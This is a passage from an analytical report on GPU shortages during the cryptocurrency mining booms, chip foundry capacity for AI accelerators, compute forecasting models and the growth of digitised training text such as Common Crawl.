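The second shortage began before mining became very profitable again. NVIDIA's RTX 3080 sold out almost immediately in September 2020, when ether cost less than $400. The card was far better value than its predecessors, and people spending more time at home during the COVID-19 pandemic wanted computers for work and games. NVIDIA's gaming revenue rose 41% in the financial year to January 2021.

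Mining added to demand for graphics cards as ether rose above $700 at the end of 2020 and $4,000 in May 2021. Jon Peddie Research estimated that miners and speculators bought about 700,000 high-end and mid-range cards in the first quarter of 2021, worth around $500 million, and that these made up 25% of cards shipped. The industry shipped around 12 million desktop cards that quarter, so both figures can be right only if the 25% refers to a narrower class of cards with shipments of about 2.8 million.

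Jon Peddie Research estimated mining demand by comparing sales of graphics cards with sales of PCs. When card sales rose above their usual ratio to PC sales, it attributed the excess to miners. This method works poorly in a pandemic because it can't distinguish a gamer who puts a new card in an old computer from a miner. The firm acknowledged that the parts shortage had made its model less precise than in 2017.

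Supply problems also affected graphics cards. A card needs memory, capacitors and voltage regulators as well as a GPU, and the prices of some parts rose by up to 70% early in 2021. Voltage regulators are simple chips that foundries make on old process nodes, where they had added little capacity because the profits were low. Carmakers, which needed similar chips, had cancelled orders in early 2020. When car sales recovered, they had to compete for capacity that foundries had since promised to electronics companies.

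Packaging materials ran short too. A GPU sits on a substrate, a small layered board that connects its thousands of contacts to the main circuit board. High-performance substrates use a special insulating film and take many steps to make, and their manufacturers could not expand quickly. A missing substrate or even a missing cheap voltage regulator could delay a card after the foundry had finished its GPU.

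By mid-2021, second-hand graphics cards from NVIDIA's and AMD's latest ranges sold for 2 to 3.5 times list price. No available data precisely separate the effects of mining, gaming demand and component shortages on this increase. Mining was probably the main reason prices stayed high in early 2021, because miners could pay far above list price and still expect a profit. But cards had already sold out in September 2020, which shows that they would have been scarce even without mining.

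### NVIDIA's mining limits and mining cards

NVIDIA tried to separate miners from gamers in both booms. The SEC found that in 2017 the company's managers wanted to sell to miners while protecting the supply for gamers, so it sold mining cards to large operations. Sales of these cards reached $150 million in the first quarter, fell to $70 million in the next and peaked at $289 million in the quarter to April 2018.

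In February 2021 NVIDIA launched the RTX 3060 gaming card with software that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed. The company then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. From May it sold most of its other new gaming cards in versions with a similar limit. The limits did not slow neural network training, so they helped researchers to the extent that they deterred miners.

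NVIDIA also launched a line of mining cards called CMP in 2021. It reported $550 million in CMP sales for the financial year to January 2022, about 2% of its revenue. Several models used older chips, but the CMP 170HX used the same die as the A100 data-centre GPU, with only 70 of its 128 processor blocks working and a fraction of the A100's memory. NVIDIA probably made it largely from dies too faulty to sell as A100s. The card still needed high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, so in this case mining drew on the same scarce inputs as AI.

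### Who was short of GPUs?

Students, many universities and some companies bought gaming cards because they got more computation for their money. ServeTheHome described administrators of deep learning systems in Silicon Valley scrambling for GTX 1080 Ti cards. The rise from $700 to $1,200 per card added $4,000 to the price of an eight-card server. In March 2018, Huang told a reporter he was frustrated that "so many developers and gamers" could not get gaming cards.

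Other scientists also had trouble buying GPUs. The Berkeley SETI Research Center, which looks for signals from extraterrestrial life, used about 100 GPUs to process data from radio telescopes. Its chief scientist, Dan Werthimer, told the BBC that "we'd like to use the latest GPUs and we can't get 'em", according to CoinGeek's *Crypto mining interferes extra terrestrial research scientists say*. University AI groups were buying from the same shops, though SETI itself is not AI research.

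Higher prices reduced a group's total computing power less than they reduced its purchases, because existing cards kept working. Suppose a laboratory spends a fixed budget evenly and replaces its cards every four years. Six months of doubled prices would halve its purchases for an eighth of that period, leaving it with about 6% fewer cards. Eighteen months would leave it with 19% fewer. It would lose a somewhat larger share of its computing power, because the missing cards would have been its newest and fastest.

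New researchers had no old cards to keep using. At 2 to 3.5 times list price, an RTX 3080 gave 12 to 21 billion FLOP/s per dollar in 32-bit arithmetic. The GTX 1080 Ti had offered 16 billion at its list price in 2017, so a student buying a first card in 2021 might have got no better value than a buyer four years earlier. Researchers could instead rent GPUs and avoid the retail market. The extra $500 that a GTX 1080 Ti cost in early 2018 would have paid for about 160 hours on one of Amazon's V100s, enough for many small experiments but not for a year of regular training.

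WRAL TechWire's *Why AI and cryptocurrency are making one type of computer chip scarce* (2018) provides the best evidence that large companies were also short of GPUs. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said of GPUs for its data centres that "we could do more if we had more of these", and that real products could have been improving. Resellers were limiting how many cards a company could buy each day. Scott's remark does not show that miners had taken the GPUs Microsoft wanted. AI companies were also ordering more, and AMD and others partly blamed a worldwide shortage of components.

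### Did gaming and data-centre GPUs compete for factory capacity?

In 2017 and 2018 they did share factory lines. TSMC made most of NVIDIA's gaming GPUs on its 16 nm process and the V100 on 12 nm, a refined version of the same process. But miners needed only a small part of that capacity. Even if they bought all 11.7 million NVIDIA cards that Prysm's method implies (69% of 16.9 million), and each used the GTX 1060's die of 200 square millimetres, the die formula used above for the V100 gives about 306 dies per wafer. At an 80% yield:

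11.7 million / (306 × 0.8) ≈ 48,000 wafers

That is about 3% of TSMC's capacity at this node over 15 months, based on roughly 1.3 million wafers a year for 2020. NVIDIA also had a strong incentive to favour the V100 if it had to choose, because data-centre GPUs earned far more per wafer. Its data-centre revenue kept growing quickly throughout the mining boom.

Memory may have been a closer link between mining and AI research. Oh reported shortages of both high-bandwidth memory and ordinary graphics memory in early 2018. AMD used high-bandwidth memory in its Vega gaming cards, which were popular with miners, and NVIDIA needed it for the V100. Mining could therefore have made V100s scarcer or more expensive to produce, though NVIDIA's sales suggest any effect was modest.

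By 2020 Samsung was making the GPUs for NVIDIA's RTX 30 gaming cards on its 8 nm process, while TSMC made the A100 on 7 nm. Miners who bought RTX 3080s therefore did not reduce the supply of wafers for the A100. The two products still competed for substrates and other parts, and the A100 needed a larger substrate.

Data-centre customers did face a shortage by the end of the period. NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in February 2022 that supply limits were most notable in the data-centre business, according to CRN's *Nvidia Doubled Workstation GPU Sales Last Year Amid Supply Issues* (2022). Yet that business had grown 58% in a year, and 71% year on year in the latest quarter. Supply was growing quickly, but not as fast as demand. Some of the missing products may have been networking equipment rather than GPUs.

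### Did training compute fall below trend?

If either shortage had held back large training runs, growth in training compute should have dipped and then recovered. Epoch AI dates a slowdown to around 2018, which fits the first mining boom, but growth then stayed at about fourfold a year. It did not rebound in 2019, when the miners had left, gaming cards were plentiful and NVIDIA's largest data-centre customers were cutting their orders, so a few months of mining demand cannot easily explain the slowdown.

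Whether growth in training compute slowed in 2021 depends on the starting point. Compute rose 2.8-fold in the 17 months from GPT-3 to Megatron-Turing NLG, the largest model of 2021 in the earlier table. At Epoch AI's rate of 4.2-fold a year, it would have risen 7.6-fold. But GPT-3 was an unusually large step. From Google's T5-11B in October 2019 to Megatron-Turing NLG two years later, compute rose 26-fold, compared with 18-fold at Epoch AI's rate.

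This test is weak even for large models, because it relies on only a handful of them and labs often published them long after training them. DeepMind trained Gopher in late 2020 but published it in December 2021, so a hardware shortage in 2021 could not have affected its training. Gopher and T5-11B also ran on Google's TPUs, and NVIDIA, which helped develop Megatron-Turing NLG, could supply its own A100s.

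The largest models provide almost no evidence of how GPU shortages affected students and universities. A group that could afford half as many cards in 2018 would have run fewer experiments or trained smaller networks, and neither change would appear in a list of record-breaking systems. A better test would be to compare the hardware reported in university papers from year to year, and to check whether groups that relied on gaming cards fell behind those with access to data-centre GPUs.

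## How fast could chip factories have switched to machine learning chips?

TSMC could have moved factory lines from phone processors to an existing GPU such as the V100 within about half a year. Before 2022 it would rarely have run short of wafers, since NVIDIA's main data-centre GPUs used only around 1% of the output at the most relevant process nodes. Designing a new chip took longer, at one to four years, and high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging were hard to expand quickly because few other products used them.

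### Changing what a factory makes

A chip factory builds circuits on a wafer layer by layer. For each layer, machines coat the wafer, shine light onto it through a patterned plate called a mask, and add or etch away material where the light fell. The masks determine which chip the factory makes. The machines and most of the process steps are the same for every chip at a given process node, so a 7 nm line that makes phone processors can start making A100s as soon as it has the right masks.

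IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains that engineers design an AI chip for one particular manufacturing process, using a kit of technical data from the factory. NVIDIA would have had to redo much of the V100's design to move it from TSMC's 12 nm lines to TSMC's 7 nm lines, or to Samsung.

Once a chip design is finished, then, switching a production line to it mostly means giving it another customer's place in the schedule. TSMC had plenty of capacity to reallocate, since mobile products brought in about half of its revenue at the start of 2018, while high-performance computing, which includes GPUs, brought in about a quarter, according to its *Q4 2017 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2018).

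### From order to finished chip

Design takes longest. NVIDIA spent four years on the chip in the GeForce 8800, while Google designed its first TPU and put it to work in 15 months. The designer then sends the finished layout to the foundry, a step called tape-out, and the foundry makes the masks. Mask-making can also fall behind. TSMC said in its *Q1 2018 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2018) that it was adding about $500 million to that year's budget to make more masks, because its customers were taping out more designs.

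Processing a wafer takes roughly three months at an advanced node. Epoch AI places this stage about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging about 8 weeks before. In a separate Epoch AI dataset, the foundry finishes the wafer 10 weeks before the chip ships, which would put the 16-week point about halfway through processing. Testing and cutting up the finished wafers takes one to four weeks, and packaging, assembly and final tests take about eight more.

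A repeat order for V100s required no new design or masks. It would take about five months (three months of processing and ten weeks of later work) if TSMC had room on its lines and the memory arrived on time.

If the lines were full, TSMC needed more equipment. A new factory can cost billions of dollars and take several years to build, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026). TSMC was relatively quick in Nanjing, China, where it broke ground in July 2016 and started producing 16 nm chips 21 months later, in April 2018. But it was moving most of the first phase's equipment from Taiwan, so some of the capacity in Nanjing was not new.

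TSMC also had two cheaper ways to expand. In 2018 it was converting 10 nm lines to 7 nm, and it said an improved 7 nm process would share more than 90% of its tools with both. It also raised the output of its existing machines by around 5% a year on average through better engineering. A 5% gain on the 1.3 million wafers a year assumed earlier for the 16 nm and 12 nm node would be 65,000 extra wafers, five to nine times as many as TSMC needed for all the V100s added in 2020.

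### The cost of a design and a wafer

The best-known public estimates of wafer prices come from a 2020 report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The wafer prices in the table are from *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs 17000*, a TechSpot article about the report. The design costs are 2018 estimates by the consulting firm IBS, from a chart in Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost*.

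| | 16/12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of mass production | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 |
| Cost of designing a chip | $106 million | $298 million | $542 million |
| Price of a wafer | $3,984 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Wafer cost of one large chip | $331 | $233 | $238 |
| Large chips per wafer | 12 | 40 | 71 |
| Investment needed to process one more wafer a year | $11,220 | $14,267 | $16,746 |

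The number of chips per wafer is the wafer price divided by the wafer cost of a chip. TechSpot describes the large chip as a die of about 600 mm² at every node, but a wafer has room for far more than 12 of those. According to Leiphone's *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan* (2020), CSET kept the number of transistors fixed at about 91 billion and let the area grow on older nodes, which fits the numbers.

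Leiphone also reports CSET's other costs for a 5 nm chip, $108 for design and $80 for packaging and testing. The $108 matches IBS's $542 million design cost spread over 5 million chips. Machine learning chips sold in far smaller numbers at the time. A $106 million design cost spread over 380,000 V100s, the number added in 2020, would be $279 per chip.

Both sets of estimates have critics. In 2014, IBS estimated that a 16/14 nm design cost about $310 million, but in 2018 it cut the estimate to $106 million. Semiconductor Engineering points out that if a 5 nm chip cost $542 million to design, only two or three would exist. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* also considers published design costs inflated, but notes that mask sets have risen in price much faster than wafers.

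*Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (Jones, 2020) disputes CSET's wafer prices. Scotten Jones has a commercial interest, since his company sells cost models to chipmakers. He objects that CSET applied the same ratio of capital to other costs at every node and wrote off about 25% of the remaining investment each year. TSMC writes off its machines in equal parts over five years, after which the cost of making a wafer falls by more than half. Jones concludes that CSET's price is too high at 5 nm and too low at 90 nm, but not wrong by a factor of ten.

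Silicon made up little of a data-centre GPU's price. At roughly $4,000 per wafer and 30 to 50 working V100s per wafer, the wafer cost of each V100 was $80 to $133, around 1% of the card's $11,458 list price. NVIDIA could therefore have paid twice as much for wafers at an extra cost per card of only about 1% of the list price.

### Why older factories were a poor substitute

Factories able to make chips at 16 nm or below accounted for only 8.5% of the world's capacity, according to *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan 2020), a CSET policy brief that used industry data from 2019. Khan estimates that AI chips made with these newer processes were at least ten times as cost-effective over three years of use as those made with older ones, counting the costs of production and operation.

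Transistors on an older process are larger and use more energy each time they switch. The table shows that one 5 nm wafer holds as many transistors as six 16/12 nm wafers, so older lines need more factory space to make the same number of transistors. The wafer cost per transistor differs by only about 40%. A buyer who used older lines would therefore have saved little or nothing on silicon, and would have needed more chips, servers and electricity for the same computation. If Jones is right about CSET's errors, the older wafers were even worse value.

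Older lines had free capacity. TSMC expanded its 28 nm lines by 15% to 20% in 2017, when customers could not get enough wafers, but many of those customers then moved to newer nodes sooner than it expected. A designer with a chip suited to 28 nm could easily have placed orders in the second half of 2018. Google had already shown that a 28 nm chip could do one kind of work very well.

### Google's first TPU: 15 months

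Google had discussed special chips for its data centres since 2006 but had always decided against them, because the few programs that would benefit could run almost free on its spare computers. That changed in 2013, when Google's engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech recognition with neural networks would require the company to double its data centres (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*). Meeting that demand with CPUs would have been very expensive.

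Google therefore started an urgent project to build a chip that would run trained networks at ten times the cost-performance of GPUs. The chip, called the TPU, had a grid of 65,536 small multipliers for 8-bit whole numbers and a peak speed of 92 trillion operations per second. Its design was simpler than a CPU's or GPU's because control circuits took up only 2% of the die. To avoid delays, engineers put the chip on a card that plugged into existing servers, as a GPU does. TPUs were running in Google's data centres in 2015.

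Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with NVIDIA's K80, which was also made on a 28 nm process, and with an Intel server CPU made at 22 nm. They used six networks that represented 95% of the demand for trained networks in Google's data centres. Weighted by how much Google used each network, one TPU was 15 times as fast as one of the K80's two chips and 29 times as fast as the CPU. Its advantage over the K80 chip ranged from none on one language network to 60-fold on a network of another type. Per watt, a whole TPU server did 14 to 16 times as much work as a K80 server.

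The need to reply to users quickly slowed the GPU. Developers of one application allowed 7 milliseconds per reply. A GPU is most efficient when it processes many requests together, but collecting them takes time. Within the limit, the K80 GPU reached just 37% of its best speed, while the TPU reached 80% of its own. Google ran the test itself and did not use the K80's higher-speed mode, but neither fact could account for a 15-fold gap. The higher-speed mode would have needed more power and cooling than the servers had.

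Four of the six networks ran slowly because the TPU had to wait for parameters from its ordinary memory, which was almost five times slower than the K80's. With more than 15 months, the team could have added faster memory, which it estimated would have made the chip about two to three times as fast.

Google's first TPU could run neural networks but not train them. Google kept buying GPUs for training because it needed numbers with fractional parts. So a rich company in a hurry could put a specialised chip into service in little over a year, using an old manufacturing process and no scarce memory or packaging, but only if the chip did not have to train networks. Google's second TPU, announced in 2017, could train networks, but it used high-bandwidth memory.

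### How foundries handled orders for Bitcoin chips

Bitcoin mining was a better test of how fast a foundry could take a large new order. Miners used dedicated chips from companies such as Bitmain in China, and TSMC made most of Bitmain's. TSMC (2017) listed cryptocurrency mining as a source of demand in its results for the quarter ending September 2017. On TSMC's January 2018 call, an analyst recalled that the company had put mining revenue for that quarter at $350 million to $400 million.

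At CSET's price for 16/12 nm wafers, that would be 88,000 to 100,000 wafers in three months. But that price is for 2020, and TSMC may have charged more in 2017. At twice the price, it would still be 44,000 to 50,000 wafers. That is about four times as many as TSMC needed for all the V100s added in 2020, even if half the V100 dies were faulty. TSMC filled these orders in a quarter when it was also supplying major phone launches. Mining demand stayed strong in the first quarter of 2018, when phone orders fell, as they usually do then. TSMC's revenue from communication chips dropped 19% from the previous quarter, while revenue from computer chips rose 30%.

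By April 2018, TSMC's 16 nm and 12 nm lines were full. C. C. Wei, then its co-chief executive, said he could not move machines to Nanjing without losing output. Yet TSMC refused to build factories for cryptocurrency miners. Its chairman, Morris Chang, had said in January that mining demand was too volatile. Chang was willing to add capacity for high-performance computing as a whole, and Wei expected accelerators such as GPUs to spread quickly in data centres because of AI.

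Chang was right to be cautious. TSMC noticed weaker mining demand at 28 nm in April 2018, and TSMC (2018) predicted in July that total mining demand would fall that summer. CoinDesk's *Chip Maker TSMC Forecasts Weaker Crypto Mining Demand in Q4* (2018) reported "continued weakness" in October. According to Bloomberg Opinion's *TSMC's Troubles Piling Up Show Risk for Global Tech* (2018), TSMC cut its growth forecast for the year three times, partly because of mining. In January 2019, Wei blamed a "sudden drop in the demand", according to CoinDesk's *Chip Maker TSMC Reports 'Big Drop' in Crypto Mining Revenue* (2019). If TSMC had begun a factory for miners in September 2017 and built it as fast as the one in Nanjing, it would have opened in June 2019, after mining demand had dropped.

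### Who gets capacity when lines are full

A foundry can protect itself against such losses by asking the customer to pay in advance. Bitmain paid TSMC in advance and lost money as a result. BitMEX Research's *Unboxing Bitmain’s IPO (Part 2)* found provisions of $493 million in Bitmain's accounts for 2017 and the first half of 2018, covering both prepayments to TSMC and write-downs of unsold stock. BitMEX Research blames much of this on three failed chip designs.

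TSMC made advance payments to its own suppliers. In 2018 it set aside about $300 million to reserve printing machines from the Dutch company ASML for nodes that were still years away. A customer that wants capacity several years ahead is asking the foundry to make similar commitments, so the foundry prefers customers who will share the risk or are likely to keep ordering. Phone makers bought new chips every year, and TSMC planned its production lines around them.

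An AI company that suddenly needed chips could easily have outbid a phone maker for wafers, because wafers made up so little of the price of a V100. But TSMC did not auction its lines each quarter, and a loyal customer that lost wafers to a one-time buyer might have gone to Samsung. A newcomer's best options were to prepay, sign a multi-year contract, or buy from NVIDIA, which already had a place in TSMC's schedule.

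### Packaging and memory before 2022

TSMC had made products with CoWoS, its form of advanced packaging, since about 2012, but for few customers. In January 2018 it expected just over 30 new CoWoS designs over the next three years, compared with 120 designs at 16 nm and 12 nm in 2018 alone. By April it was expanding CoWoS because makers of graphics and networking chips wanted more.

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, but NVIDIA's output gives a minimum. The silicon base under a V100 has to hold the 815 mm² processor and four memory stacks of about 92 mm² each:

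815 + 4 × 92 = 1,183 mm²

A wafer yields at most 40 bases of that size, by the formula used earlier for dies. Packaging the roughly 490,000 V100s and A100s added in 2020 therefore took at least 12,000 wafers, or 1,000 a month. This is a minimum for TSMC's total capacity, since other customers also used CoWoS. Analysts' estimates collected by Epoch AI put that capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023.

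The same GPUs needed about 2.1 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, four for each V100 and five for each A100. Memory makers can produce the individual chips on lines similar to those for ordinary computer memory. But they must then make connections through the silicon and stack the chips, which takes special equipment and adds chances of a fault.

This is why packaging and memory could run short while wafers did not. TSMC could double NVIDIA's wafer supply by postponing about 1% of other customers' orders at the same node. To double NVIDIA's supply of CoWoS packaging, TSMC had to buy and install equipment, because there were few other orders to postpone.

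### What happened when demand surged after 2022

The generative AI boom tested how fast chip factories could switch to machine learning chips. NVIDIA's revenue rose 126% in the fiscal year ending January 2024, and its data-centre revenue roughly tripled. Some of the increase came from higher prices per chip, so the number of chips grew less than revenue. Even so, TSMC and memory suppliers raised output a great deal in about a year.

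Packaging was the first bottleneck, and Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were still the main limits on AI chip production in 2025. TSMC expanded packaging fast once it decided to. Its capacity reached 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, almost five times the level two years earlier. The memory maker Micron estimates that the market for high-bandwidth memory grew from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. At SK Hynix, high-bandwidth memory rose from 30% to 40% of computer memory revenue in a single quarter of 2024.

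Wafers ran short later. By 2026 AI chips were moving to the 3 nm node, where they competed with new phone processors for wafers. CNAS (2026), a policy research centre in Washington, quotes Wei: "The bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption." Epoch AI estimates that TSMC had increased its 3 nm production from 72,000 wafers in the first quarter of 2024 to 400,000 in the last quarter of 2025.

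The order of events supports the view that packaging and memory would also have been the tightest inputs before 2022. But the later wafer shortage is a reason not to assume that AI chips could have taken over most of TSMC's production lines. Wafers became scarce soon after a year in which AI chips used only about a tenth of leading-node supply, because other customers still wanted the rest.

### What a buyer could have had in 2018 or 2020

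The table shows four possible orders in 2020, spread over a year. "OpenAI's machine" is the cluster of 10,000 V100s used for GPT-3, and "NVIDIA's output" is the 490,000 V100s and A100s added that year. The wafer shares assume 2.6 million wafers a year at the 16/12 nm and 7 nm nodes together.

| Order | GPUs | Share of wafers at both nodes | Packaging wafers a month, at least | Price of the cards |
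|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × OpenAI's machine | 100,000 | 0.1% | 200 | $1.1 billion |
| 100 × OpenAI's machine | 1 million | 0.8–1.3% | 2,100 | $11 billion |
| 10 × NVIDIA's output | 4.9 million | 4–6% | 10,000 | $60 billion |
| 100 × NVIDIA's output | 49 million | 38–60% | 100,000 | $600 billion |

A company that wanted a machine ten times the size of OpenAI's would have needed about a fifth of NVIDIA's output for the year. It could probably have had the cards within a year by ordering early, though some of them would otherwise have gone to other buyers. A machine a hundred times the size of OpenAI's would have needed twice NVIDIA's entire output. The wafers would have been easy to find, but TSMC would have had to triple the packaging it did for NVIDIA, and memory makers would have had to do the same. Packaging capacity grew about 2.2-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, and at that pace tripling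 it would have taken around a year and a half.

At the same pace, building enough packaging capacity would have taken about three years for ten times NVIDIA's output and about six years for a hundred times. These estimates are rough, because a small operation can sometimes grow faster than a large one, and a buyer's prepayment might have sped up the expansion. The largest orders would not have been placed anyway, because no company in 2020 was about to spend $60 billion on GPUs, let alone $600 billion.

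Production started from a lower base in 2018. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue that year was $2.9 billion, enough to buy at most 256,000 V100s at list price. An order for 100,000 would therefore have been at least 39% of a year's supply, and an order for a million at least 3.9 years' worth. The timing of an order also mattered more. In April the 12 nm lines were full and high-bandwidth memory was scarce, but by the autumn cryptocurrency miners had stopped ordering and TSMC was lowering its forecasts, so it would have welcomed a buyer with cash.

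### How forecasters model the switch

People who forecast AI progress need to know how far training runs can grow before factories have to expand. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* estimates the size of future training runs by multiplying a developer's projected spending on one run, capped at a share of national income, by a forecast of FLOP per dollar. This method works if a buyer can always get chips at the expected price, which the table suggests was true for orders up to about ten times the size of OpenAI's machine.

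Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, models the hardware more directly. In simplified form:

compute for the largest training run = the world's computing capacity × the share used for that run

The two factors grow at different speeds. The share can rise quickly, because owners only need to use existing chips differently or foundries to change what they make. Davidson models the share as rising faster once AI's economic value becomes obvious, until it reaches a ceiling. After that, training runs can grow only as fast as total capacity and better chips allow. By the mid-2020 figures, OpenAI's machine had about 1.5% of the combined speed of all NVIDIA data-centre chips, so the share could have grown at most 67-fold. Shifting wafers from phones to GPUs would have raised the ceiling.

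A single share is a good approximation for wafers but a poor one for a finished GPU, which needs three inputs at once. A more careful model would take the smallest of three numbers:

GPUs per year = min(wafers × working dies per wafer, packaging wafers × GPUs per packaging wafer, memory stacks ÷ stacks per GPU)

If TSMC had given a tenth of its 16/12 nm wafers to the V100 in 2020, those 130,000 wafers would have yielded 3.9 to 6.5 million working processors. The packaging NVIDIA used that year was enough for about 490,000 GPUs, so at least seven out of eight processors would have had to wait for packaging and memory.

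## How much text had been digitised, and who paid for it?

By 2020 the public web contained roughly 70 to 100 trillion tokens of text good enough to train a language model. Governments, news agencies, companies and unpaid users had produced nearly all of it for their own purposes. AI developers initially paid only to collect and clean it, but using pirated books led to legal costs in 2025.

### From parliaments and newswires to the web

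In the 1980s, researchers who needed a lot of machine-readable text looked for organisations that had already typed it. Canada's parliament publishes its debates in English and French, and by 1990 IBM's translation researchers had obtained about 100 million words of the English text, along with the matching French. News agencies sent their stories to newspapers by wire, so they had electronic copies. The Linguistic Data Consortium, founded at the University of Pennsylvania in 1992, distributed such text to researchers. Its English Gigaword collection of 2003 contained about 1.8 billion words from four news services.

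The web added far more, mostly from people who were not paid to write. Volunteers started Wikipedia in 2001, and OpenAI counted 3 billion tokens in the English edition for GPT-3. Programmers shared code on GitHub, where OpenAI collected 179 gigabytes of Python files in May 2020, or about 45 billion tokens at four bytes per token.

Forums held even more text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates in its 2024 revision that Reddit users had written about 600 billion tokens and were recently adding 75 billion a year. The daily posting figures it cites would give only 5 billion a year, but Reddit counted about 2 billion comments in 2020. At 21 tokens each, those comments alone come to 42 billion tokens, so the higher rate is closer.

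### Analogue and digital storage

*The World’s Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) is the usual source for the world's shift to digital storage. Hilbert and López multiplied the number of devices of each kind, from paper books to hard disks, by the information each could hold, and summed the results. Because the same film takes up less space when it is compressed well, they converted everything to the size it would have had under the best compression of 2007. The full inventory covers 60 technologies and draws on more than 1,100 sources, according to *How to Measure the World’s Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (Hilbert and López, 2012).

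By this measure, storage capacity grew from 2.6 exabytes (2.6 billion gigabytes) in 1986 to about 300 exabytes in 2007. Hilbert (2017), in *Information Quantity*, gives 4,600 exabytes for 2014. Digital devices made up 25% of capacity in 2000 and 94% in 2007. USC's *How Much Information Is There in the World?* (2011) dates digital storage overtaking analogue to 2002. The researchers had good compression data only for 1986, 1993, 2000 and 2007, so 2002 is probably an interpolation. Assuming steady rates of change between 2000 and 2007 gives the same year.

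These totals are a poor guide to text, because most of the analogue storage was videotape. *What Is the Content of the World's Technologically Mediated Information and Communication* (Hilbert, 2014) attributes 72% of all capacity in 2000 to video cassettes and similar tapes. Text's share rose from 0.2% in 1986 to about 20%, or some 60 exabytes, in 2007. But "text" here includes financial and scientific databases, and the inventory counts empty disk space as well as full. Hilbert also had to guess the contents of people's hard disks from the mix of internet traffic. By comparison, all the plain text on the pages in Google's index in 2024 would fill less than 0.002 exabytes.

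Disk prices fell fast enough to make storing a training corpus very cheap. The table shows the cost of disks for one terabyte of plain text, about 250 billion tokens, which is slightly less than GPT-3 was trained on. Prices up to 2004 are the lowest or nearly the lowest retail offers in *Historical Notes about the Cost of Hard Drive Storage Space*, and some are in Canadian dollars. The last two are average prices paid by Backblaze, which buys disks in bulk, from its *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte*.

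| Date | Price per gigabyte | Disks for one terabyte of text |
|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | US$193,000 | US$193 million |
| May 1988 | US$16,000 | US$16 million |
| January 1995 | C$810 | C$810,000 |
| December 2000 | C$6.90 | C$6,900 |
| April 2004 | C$1.15 | C$1,150 |
| End of 2017 | US$0.033 | US$33 |
| November 2022 | US$0.0144 | US$14 |

Storage prices halved about every 16 months from 1980 to 2004, but only about every three years from 2004 to 2017. The slowdown hardly mattered for text. In 2004 a university could already store a terabyte for less than the price of a good computer, and it didn't have that much text to store.

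### Common Crawl

Gil Elbaz, an entrepreneur, sold an advertising company to Google in 2003 and worked there for four years. He came to worry that Google's private copy of the web gave it too great an advantage over other innovators. In 2007 he founded Common Crawl to give researchers and small companies the kind of data that only large search engines had, according to *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024). Common Crawl began collecting pages in 2008, and for most of its history its users were mainly researchers from many fields.

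Common Crawl was very cheap to run. Tax filings show that Elbaz's foundation gave it about $4 million between 2007 and 2022, and Microsoft added $155,000. It had three employees in 2023. According to Common Crawl's own history, Amazon has stored the archive without charge since 2012, and anyone can download it free. The archive held 9.5 petabytes in mid-2023. At Backblaze's 2022 disk price, the disks for one copy would have cost about $137,000, though running them for years would have cost much more.

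Common Crawl publishes each crawl separately. A crawl in 2013 covered about 2 billion pages, and since 2017 there has been roughly one a month, with 3 to 5 billion pages each. The average page also grew, from about 6,100 bytes of plain text in 2013 to 8,200 in 2021. At four bytes per token, a single crawl therefore grew from about 3 trillion tokens to between 6 and 10 trillion:

(3 to 5 billion pages) × 8,200 / 4 ≈ 6 to 10 trillion tokens

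About half the pages in each crawl had appeared in an earlier one, so adding up the crawls would overstate the total. Villalobos's team counts over 250 billion page captures by 2024 but only 75 billion different addresses, which hold about 130 trillion tokens.

To choose pages, the crawler ranks websites by harmonic centrality. A site gets one point for every site that links to it directly, half a point for every site two links away, a third of a point for every site three links away, and so on. The crawler collects more pages from sites with higher scores. This keeps out much of the spam, but it also favours well-connected sites, and Baack points out that it makes pages by marginalised communities less likely to appear.

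Common Crawl's main engineer told Baack that it covers a "very, very small" share of the web. It copies only a sample of pages from each website, even Wikipedia. It discards most images and respects blocks on crawlers, such as those set by Facebook and the New York Times. Its computers are in the United States, so multilingual sites often send it the English version.

Common Crawl also does little to clean what it collects. Staff leave in hate speech, for instance, because some researchers want to study it. Developers had to remove menus, error messages, duplicates and junk themselves, or use a version that another group had already filtered. For GPT-3, OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl and kept 570 gigabytes, which still made up more than 80% of the tokens it assembled. Baack found that at least 30 of 47 language models published between 2019 and October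 2023 had used filtered Common Crawl data.

### Estimating all the public text

Nobody has a full copy of the web to count, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated its size from Google's search results. They measured how often 100 chosen words appear in a large sample of web pages, then looked up how many results Google reported for each. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index has about 250 billion pages, which was their median estimate. Estimates from individual words varied widely, with a 95% range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion pages.

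They then multiplied by the average text on a page and divided by the bytes in a token:

250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published median is somewhat higher, at 510 trillion (95% range 130 to 2,100 trillion), because it comes from a simulation that varies all three inputs.

Two adjustments turn this into a stock of useful training text. Experiments with filtering suggested that developers could keep 10% to 40% of web text after removing duplicates without losing much performance. Models can also learn from reading the same text several times, though each repeat helps less, and the team judged that repetition was worth three to five times as much text. Taking the middle of both ranges on a multiplicative scale:

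510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.9 ≈ 400 trillion tokens

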